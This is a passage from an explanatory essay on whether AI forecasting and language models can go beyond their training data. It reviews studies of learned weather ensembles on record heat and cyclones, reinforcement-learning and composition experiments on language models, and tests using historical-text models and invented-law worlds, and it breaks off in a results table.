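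Two later papers dispute this reading. The learned models are trained to minimize squared error, so the best single forecast they can give is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 39°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C. The best forecast is 40°C, which is exact if the high beats the record by one degree but two degrees too low if it beats the record by three. The error grows with the margin even though the forecaster knows the exact odds. HRES is a single simulation and doesn't average, so it reaches extreme values more often.

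In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore compared ensembles, which produce many possible forecasts. They tested two learned systems, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, against ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ones. On these records, the physical ensemble's average forecast was off by 2.8 to 4.1°C, and the learned ensembles' average forecasts were off by 1.4 to 2.9°C.

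After a standard statistical correction, the physical ensemble matched the learned ones on both measures, so these figures alone don't show that the networks handle unprecedented heat especially well. The learned ensembles still scored better on metrics that also penalize false alarms. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) examined how forecast error changes as weather goes further beyond the record. The study measured that distance in standard deviations of each place's monthly extremes and scored forecasts on both missed records and false alarms. In two-day forecasts, four learned ensembles had 18% to 34% lower error than the physical ensemble at the old heat record, and 55% to 62% lower error two standard deviations beyond it. For wind, two of the four lost their advantage for the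 most extreme values in long forecasts, and a small version of GenCast was worse throughout.

WeatherNext 2's large advantage over the physical ensemble on extreme heat comes mainly from avoiding false alarms. The physical ensemble predicted heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, and in those, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's.

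Van Velthoven and colleagues' findings directly conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues on temperature forecasts from the single-forecast models. Zhang and colleagues scored the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues, also using 2020, scored all the models against ERA5 and then separately against the operational analysis. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues.

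ERA5 and the operational analysis are both estimates of the actual weather, and they often disagree about whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again missed fewer records, 50% to 52% compared with 62% to 63%.

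Zhang and colleagues had also expected ensembles to have similar trouble extrapolating, since they learn from the same history. The heat results count against this as a prediction about how well ensembles forecast compared with physical models. They don't show whether the networks extrapolate, because heat that breaks a record in one town may be common in another. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) makes the same point about the label "record-breaking".

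### Newer models on tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. GenCast and FourCastNet 3 forecast 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, while an operational version of GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast 53 storms from 2025. The paper scored each ensemble by the probability it gave to the places the storm actually went, using only storms that all the compared models had detected often enough.

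| Learned ensemble | Storms scored | Share on which it beat the physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast, 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| FourCastNet 3, 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast (operational), 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN, 2025 | 41 | 90% |

In 2025, the two learned ensembles also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. But they underestimated peak winds in short- and medium-range forecasts, and the spread of their forecasts didn't reliably match the actual uncertainty.

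These results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment because the two studies tested different things. Chalumeau and colleagues didn't remove strong cyclones from training, so most of their storms were new cases of a familiar strength. The better results were also mainly for location, which the FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms had forecast well too. Sun and colleagues note that a cyclone's path depends largely on the surrounding winds, which are not rare. Unusual paths can still be hard to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physical models on paths overall but not on rare sudden turns.

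The findings on physical consistency differ for a similar reason. Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether storms with lower pressure also had stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's operational analysis. A model can reproduce this relationship and still violate the balance of forces around a storm's centre.

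Forecast winds may also be too weak partly because of the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also trained on a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its predictions of path, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. This suggests better labels can reduce the error, but not that the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

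### Novelty of place and novelty of degree

There is better evidence that AI models can forecast weather that is new to a region than weather more extreme than any in their training data. FourCastNet applied much of what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, and GraphCast probably did something similar for Dubai. Sun and colleagues suggest that storms from distant regions may lie close together in a network's internal representation. Applying what was learned in one region to another would then be interpolation within that representation, much as magnesium compounds resembled the training data of a materials model that had trained without them.

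In the clearest test of whether AI models can forecast events stronger than any similar ones in their training data, one model was trained without Category 3 to 5 storms and failed badly. Newer ensembles may do better, but good scores on events that break local records can't show this, because the training data may include equally strong events from elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model.

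Someone deciding whether to trust a forecast would therefore want to know whether the training data contains a similar event of at least the same strength. Judging similarity takes knowledge of the subject. Meteorologists could explain why deep storms outside the tropics didn't help with forecasting tropical cyclones because they already understood how both work. For a question beyond human knowledge, there may be nobody who can say which earlier cases are similar in the ways that matter.

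Weather forecasters also have a record of successes and failures, which many other novel tasks lack. Sun and colleagues could see that FourCastNet failed on strong storms only because they had the actual pressures to compare with its forecasts. But some uses of weather models already go beyond what anyone can observe. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would send it along a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. It may be useful for emergency planning, but it never happened, so there are no measurements to check it against.

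*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) re-ran the 2017 storm at Oroville Dam in California under the conditions of a future climate. It also had no observations to compare the results with, so it used a physical simulation as a "pseudo-reality". Two of the learned models lost almost all of the effect of the changed climate within 24 hours. That counts as a failure only if the simulation is roughly right, which no measurement can confirm directly.

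## How far language models go beyond the problems they were trained on

Language models train on so much text that researchers can rarely tell whether it included a given test problem, or one much like it. One way around this is to generate problems with a program, train a model further on some kinds and test it on others. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMEGA*, using 40 problem generators that cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. They adapted the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity to distinguish three kinds of generalization.

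| Kind | Problem in training | Problem in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (a harder instance) | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a regular dodecagon |
| Compositional (known methods combined) | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$ |
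| Transformative (a different method) | Count the five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the words of length $n$ one can form from $n-1$ each of a, b and c |

In the compositional example, the polynomials factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is their common factor, $x^2+1$. Solving the problem combines the idea of a common factor, from one training task, with factoring polynomials, from the other.

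The transformative example looks like its training problem, which a solver can handle by going through the cases of three c's, two c's and one c. For a general $n$ there are too many cases, so it is much easier to count all $3^n$ strings of length $n$ and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives $3^n-3$.

The transformative test requires a method that the extra training did not teach. However, the method, counting everything and subtracting the exceptions, is a standard technique that the pre-training text almost certainly contains. A model that fails the test has failed to switch to a suitable known method, which is easier than inventing one that nobody knows.

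### What further training improved

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems for each kind of generalization. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program marks the final answers right or wrong, and training makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed the same patterns.

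Accuracy also improved on harder problems, but unevenly. Training on the two easiest levels of a logic puzzle raised the model's accuracy on those levels by 61 percentage points, from about 30%, and on harder levels by 53 points. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points on familiar levels but only 8 on harder ones. Accuracy on highest common factors rose from 6% to 10% at level 3, but stayed at 3% at level 5, even when the training included every level up to 4.

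The model did worse at combining skills. It learned the separate skills well, often reaching over 69% accuracy, and in one case it gained nearly 70 points on problems about rotated polygons. But on problems that needed two of these skills together, accuracy mostly improved by 6 points or less, and it didn't improve at all when the problems combined common factors and polynomial roots. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, most of the gain disappeared, and replacing both often cancelled or reversed it.

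On problems that needed a different method, accuracy mostly stayed near zero after training. It rose 10 points on one of the seven sets, but the model's written solutions still used the old method, which happened to work on the simpler problems. On another set, about the rank of matrices, the model scored 70% on the unfamiliar problems before training. Training lowered that score by 30 points while raising accuracy on the familiar problems by 56. The model could already use a suitable method, and rewarding the routine one made it do so less often.

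### Correct steps and wrong answers

*OMEGA* can't show what the models learned before the extra training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training language models from scratch on an artificial task, so the researchers knew everything in the training data. They studied *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

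The task uses two operations on strings of letters. Rotation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem names two operations to apply in order, and the model must write the string after each step.

The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time when the test used the same pairs of operations as training. When training covered three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, their accuracy fell to 0.01%. Accuracy was zero when training contained only double rotations and the test involved shifting. The wrong outputs were often partly right, since a looser measure of overlap with the correct text fell only from 1 to 0.69 on the new pair.

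Zhao and colleagues also scored the steps and the answer separately.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift–shift | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate–rotate | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift only | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate only | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Their explanation is that the model carries out the most similar pair of operations it has trained on. Asked to rotate APPLE twice, it correctly writes NCCYR after the first rotation. The second rotation should bring back APPLE, but the model shifts the letters instead, as it did after a rotation in training, and answers CCYRN. The first step is correct only because both pairs begin with a rotation.

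The reverse case, a right answer reached through a wrong step, occurs because rotating and shifting happen to give the same result in either order. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN. When a problem calls for shifting first, a model trained only on rotating and then shifting writes NCCYR as its intermediate string instead of PPLEA, but still reaches the right answer. Someone who checked only the answers would conclude that the model had generalized perfectly.

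In this experiment, correct reasoning didn't make a correct answer likely, and some correct answers followed incorrect reasoning. Both findings matter for tasks with no known answer, because people may want to judge a model's conclusion by reading its reasoning.

The training data was very narrow, though. A model trained only on rotate–shift has seen no examples showing that the order of the instructions matters, so a rule that ignores the order and one that follows it fit the data equally well. Even three of the four pairs give a model little reason to learn a general rule rather than a list of known pairs. People's writing contains far more combinations. The models quickly learned the unseen pair when it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training, which suggests that they already had most of what they needed.

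Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or removing letters to make four.

Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem to support their view that reasoning is tied to the training distribution. Like the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, it sets an upper limit on a model's error in use, and this limit rises with the distance between the training distribution and the distribution the model meets in use. But an upper limit can't show that the error will be large, even when the two distributions are far apart.

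### Counting success over many attempts

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training models to reason. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each final answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

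The argument turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a certain problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=1\%$, a single attempt will probably fail, but 256 attempts include a correct one 92% of the time. A large $k$ therefore shows which problems a model can solve, even if it usually gets them wrong.

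Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

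An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks each question once, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off during a training run. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

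A base model might also reach correct answers by luck, through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading its solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound throughout. Results followed the same pattern on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but their experiments needed only 128 to 1,024.

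The training method makes this result plausible. GRPO compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another, so if all of them are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including a correct one. Training therefore mostly strengthens solutions that the model already finds fairly often.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) repeats the finding on a small scale. It examines 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved after reinforcement learning but got wrong before it when always choosing the most probable next token. When the original model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. Since the original model could already solve these problems,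 they couldn't have revealed a new ability.

### Training for longer

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. In a 2025 paper on "prolonged" reinforcement learning, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argued that it does. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues independently tested the resulting models in *MATH-Beyond* (2025).

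Researchers started with about 54,000 competition problems at high-school level and kept those that at least one of several small open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. For each trained model, they then took the problems its base model had failed to solve and counted how many the trained model could solve, also within 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Training method | Problems its base failed | Solved after training |
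|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | Prolonged reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | The same, for longer | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning with more exploration | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

The models trained for longest solved some problems that their base models had failed to solve, but not many. Some of these successes may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so the base model might have solved a few of the "unsolvable" problems in another 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1's result is harder to explain by chance. Its training encouraged more varied attempts, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues think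 may be why it did better.

*Distillation* trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Distilled models score much higher, but they have different bases and training, so the comparison is rough. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model outperformed its base at every number of attempts. This suggests that small models can learn to solve these problems and that reinforcement learning usually fails to find the solutions. But no stronger model can supply solutions to a problem that no one has solved.

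Two papers from 2026 also give limited support to the case for more training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* restarted training after progress seemed to have stopped. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, though most of the overall improvement from reinforcement learning came from putting answers in the expected format. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This improved Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models both on single attempts and over 256 attempts. The teacher supplied the new reasoning patterns, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can consolidate such patterns, but not that it discovers them.

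### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a stronger reply to Yue and colleagues in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They suspected that earlier studies found no new abilities because the base models could already solve most of the test problems, which left little to learn. So they designed a task that couldn't have appeared in the base model's training data.

Researchers wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, `func_16` deletes a character if it repeats the one before it, and `func_15` puts angle-shaped quotation marks around every character. The researchers first taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The order of the functions can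 matter. Applying `func_16` and then `func_15` to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b».

The tests used functions that hadn't appeared in the reinforcement learning and chains of functions longer than any in it. A model trained only on single functions scored about 90% on single functions but stayed near zero on chains of three or more. A model trained on chains of two improved from 5% to about 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. It could not have memorized these longer chains, so it must have learned something general about applying one function after another.

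On easy problems, the base model caught up as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. On chains of five, however, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide a new ability.

Reinforcement learning itself seems to have mattered. A model trained instead on correct worked solutions to the same two-function problems never got above 2.6% on chains of three. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the errors on these chains came from ignoring part of the chain, such as by applying only one function. Afterwards, these errors disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

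The skill even carried over to *Countdown*, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 36, one solution is $(5+7)\times3$. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on chains of string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it solved 35%. A model that had the same string training but had not learned the basic arithmetic of Countdown failed completely.

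Yuan and colleagues point out that these results may explain the poor scores on combined methods in *OMEGA*, where training rewarded each skill separately but never rewarded combining them. By this account, the models lacked general practice at combining skills, which they could have gained from combinations other than those tested.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that even this has limits. It applied reinforcement learning to a model on chains of three to five arithmetic problems in a finite number system. The model improved substantially if it had earlier studied some worked examples of chains of two. Without them it didn't improve at all, although it could do every individual step. The paper describes this as "in tension" with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, which their model sometimes solved by itself,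 while a model that starts with longer chains may never produce a correct answer to reinforce.

The structure of the combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models trained on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, representing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first, such as $(a+b)\times(c+d)$, and still had trouble with trees that branch repeatedly to the right, such as $a-(b\div(c+d))$.

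These experiments are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability, but they support the weaker claim that any abilities it adds are close to what the model can already do. The clearest gains come from artificial tasks with clean, separate steps, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real mathematics or science may not divide into steps so cleanly.

### Do the results apply to current models?

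Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the exact scores are unlikely to carry over. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only problems that o4-mini or GPT-5-Mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, could solve in at most two attempts. Every problem in their benchmark was therefore easy for a stronger model, even though some small model had failed it 1,024 times. Human difficulty was a poor guide to which problems the small models would fail, since GPT-5 rated the typical one only 4 out of 10 in difficulty for people.

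Sun and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) without training them further. Accuracy started near 100% on the easiest levels and fell towards zero on the hardest. Giving the models more attempts helped at moderate levels, but every attempt failed on the hardest level of a problem about distributing letters among containers. A program that solves the same problem systematically needs to keep track of only 36 situations.

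DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the main cause of failure. On matrix problems it got wrong, calculation made up about 65% of the text at the easiest level and less than 40% at the hardest, as guesses replaced it. The calculations it wrote were more accurate at the harder levels. In about 38% of the models' wrong responses at the easiest level, the model had written the correct answer and then changed it. Better training could fix such habits, and an assistant that can write and run code could avoid most of the calculation. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and AI systems have solved some open problems in mathematics, so where these four models failed doesn't show where current ones do.

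The findings of Zhao and colleagues seem to depend less on model size. Their models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and failed in similar ways, as did two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the letter task. But the fine-tuning results show how models generalize from a narrow task added at the end of training, rather than how a large model generalizes from everything it learned earlier. Zhao and colleagues also note that the training data of commercial models is secret, so outsiders can't measure how different a question is from it.

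The dispute over reinforcement learning is also hard to settle for commercial systems, because settling it requires a comparison with the base model, and companies rarely release the base models behind their best systems. The 2026 experiments mostly revisit the dispute on open models. The dependence on occasional success probably applies to commercial systems too, because it follows from the training method. A stronger base model occasionally solves harder problems, so reinforcement learning can improve its performance on them, but if every attempt at a problem fails, there is still nothing to reinforce.

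### What recombination explains and what it limits

*Recombination* means solving a new task by combining methods that each appeared in training. It accounts for much of the evidence so far. Models can chain functions in ways they have never practised if they know each function and have had some practice at chaining. They fail if a component is missing, as when the model without Countdown basics tried to play Countdown.

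People often conclude that a system which only recombines can't produce anything very new. The number of combinations makes this doubtful. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a model can't learn each one separately. With $m$ skills and $T$ steps there are

$$m^T$$

possible chains. The 25 functions in Yuan and colleagues' experiment form 625 chains of two, 15,625 chains of three and about 95 trillion chains of ten. The library of 10,000 lemmas in the earlier example gives $10^{40}$ ordered sequences of ten. Almost none of these can have appeared in any training data, and some of them may be proofs that mathematicians have failed to find for a century.

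The large number of combinations also makes a useful one hard to find. A computer that tested a million combinations per second would need about three years to test all the chains of ten functions, and more than $10^{26}$ years to test all the sequences of ten lemmas. A model has to rank promising combinations far above the rest, and it learns to do this from training on earlier problems. It may fail when the right combination looks unpromising based on those problems. In *OMEGA*, for example, models kept counting cases when subtraction was easier. Errors also accumulate. In the string experiment, accuracy roughly halved with each added function, from 64% on chains of two to about 30% on three and 15% on four.

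Whether reinforcement learning added an ability or only made it more reliable matters little in practice when a verifier can check the model's answers. Pass@k with k = 1,024 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts is correct, but the person using the model still has to know which one. If a proof assistant can check every attempt, even a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries is valuable. Reliability matters most when nobody can check the attempts, because the user can't tell the one correct answer from about a thousand wrong ones.

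Whether recombination limits novelty also depends on what counts as a component, since everything is a recombination if the components are small enough. If the components are whole methods, such as counting by cases or factoring a polynomial, recombining them can't produce a method that isn't already among them. But a model that can also combine smaller steps might build a new one. The experiments on functions and letters can't test this, because the researchers fixed the components in advance. A more direct test is to withhold an idea that people have already discovered and see whether a model can arrive at it.

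## Tests of discovery with the answer withheld

A researcher can withhold a known answer from a model in two ways. One is to train the model only on text from before people found the answer. The other is to invent a world with its own laws and ask the model to work them out. Either way, the answer is missing from the training data, but the researcher knows it and can score the model's attempt to discover it.

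### Training text that ends at a past date

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of the first kind in early 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes the test as giving an AI system everything people knew before 1911. The system would pass if it produced general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. A current assistant can't take this test because its training text explains general relativity. It could play the part of a physicist in 1911, but nobody could tell whether it had worked out the theory or remembered it.

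The cut-off date determines how much of the discovery is withheld. Einstein had already proposed in a 1907 review article that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent, and he later built general relativity on that idea. A 1911 cut-off leaves the idea in the training data and withholds only the theory, while a 1906 cut-off would withhold both.

In a strict version of this "Einstein test", the developers first hand over the system's design and training procedure. Independent experts then choose a breakthrough that the system has not seen and collect everything known before it. They describe the open questions of the time, trying not to single out the clues that turned out to matter. If the system requests an experiment that was possible at the time, the experts supply the data. If the experiment wasn't possible, the system may design another approach, and the experts must have it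 carried out. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better, and fails if it gives up or insists on a wrong answer.

These tests first require a language model trained only on old text, and several groups have trained one. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis produced GPT-1900, whose training text ends in 1900. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie-1930 in April 2026, and *Introducing talkie* describes it as the largest such model they know of. Its training text includes newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) explains that the text stops at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present TypewriterLM, whose training text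 ends just before the First World War.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Score on easy school science | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 37% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43% | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 56% | 34.5% |

The last two columns come from tests that Luo and colleagues ran on all three models.

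GPT-1900 has come closest to an Einstein test. After its main training, it was trained further on old physics texts, then to follow instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning task described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model receives experimental evidence that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot bodies, or radioactive decay, and must work out why its physics fails. The v6 model scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on text up to 1905, which includes Max Planck's early work but not special relativity.

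This task is easier than the one physicists faced. The prompt presents an anomaly that turned out to matter, while a physicist in 1900 had many puzzles and didn't know which would overturn the theory. Explaining why an old theory fails is also easier than proposing a new one. Reinforcement learning also requires some way to grade explanations, and if the grading draws on modern physics, the rewards can steer the model towards modern ideas even though it has never trained on modern text. The score is also somewhat inflated because the project picked the version of the model from the point in training where the score peaked.

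### Later knowledge in old text

An Einstein test is invalid if the answer has leaked into the training data, and old text is hard to keep free of later additions. Libraries add stamps, catalogue entries and notes about donors to the books they scan. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". They removed such traces from their own collection, but some dating errors remained. A catalogue may date a journal by the year it was founded, so volumes printed decades later can pass a 1913 cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. Talkie-1930 correctly identified who was US president in 1936. The standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34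 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a separate version trained without it.

Teaching a model to answer questions is another source of leaks, because developers usually do this with examples written by people today or by modern language models. Willison (2026) notes that Talkie's developers used questions and answers from pre-1931 reference works, but Luo and colleagues point out that its later training included feedback from a modern AI system. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if all its words came from a single pre-1913 passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the first thousand questions, which human reviewers checked for modern knowledge.

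Luo and colleagues measured leakage in two ways, using a list of historical events from 1700 to 2025. The first measures how surprising a model finds a description of an event together with its year:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

Here $P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the description. For the historical models, surprise began to rise around the cut-off and stayed higher for later events. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the historical models lack most later knowledge, but an average over many events can hide a few leaks.

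In the second method, the model answers direct questions about 1,744 events, and a modern language model judges the answers. The strict criterion requires an answer to give the right year and add something correct that wasn't in the question. TypewriterLM met this criterion for 0.1% of events after its cut-off, and Talkie-1930 met it for none. Without the year requirement, the figures were 0.6% and 0.9%.

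Low leakage scores partly result from poor recall. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events before its cut-off, although its training text probably covered most of them. If the text had covered later events equally well, the model would have recalled about 6.2% of those too. Its score of 0.1% on later events therefore suggests that the text covered up to 2% of them as well as it covered the earlier ones, but this estimate rests on a single correct answer out of 1,168. The test also covers only famous events, and one leaked page about curved space could be enough to invalidate an Einstein test.

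### Why the failure of a small model proves little

None of these models has rediscovered relativity in the results described here, but they also have trouble with school science. On the harder of two sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get about 25% right, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-1900 scored 24%, TypewriterLM 28% and Talkie-1930 36%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 52%. If a system can't answer these questions, we can't infer from its failure to invent general relativity whether language models in general could.

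Some of the weakness comes from the wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 14. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found that results also depended on how models were tested on questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930. Talkie-1930 did best among open models at giving high probability to authentic answers from the period, but commercial models did better when models had to write their own answers.

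The main obstacle is the supply of text. The amount of writing people left in 1911 is limited and fixed. Talkie-1930 needed 13 billion parameters to match GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion, on the original common-sense questions. Talkie's developers planned a GPT-3-level successor, but the models that solve hard physics problems today train on far more text, nearly all of it written after Einstein.

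A success would be more informative than a failure, provided the developers could rule out a leak of the answer into the training data. This is harder with a larger model, because it memorizes more of that data, including any misdated journals.

### Worlds with invented laws

The second approach avoids the shortage of old text by having testers make up the laws. No one has written the answer down, so testers can use this approach on even the strongest current models.

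Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built such a test at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which introduced it in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026). Their system, Albert, divides the work of a laboratory among several copies of a language model. One explores the world, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses what to test, a fourth operates the instruments, and a fifth summarizes the records when they grow too long. The cycle repeats until the system submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

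ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports results for five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. Each model had three runs in each world, and only the best run counted.

| World | Rules found by GPT-5.5 | Rules found by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
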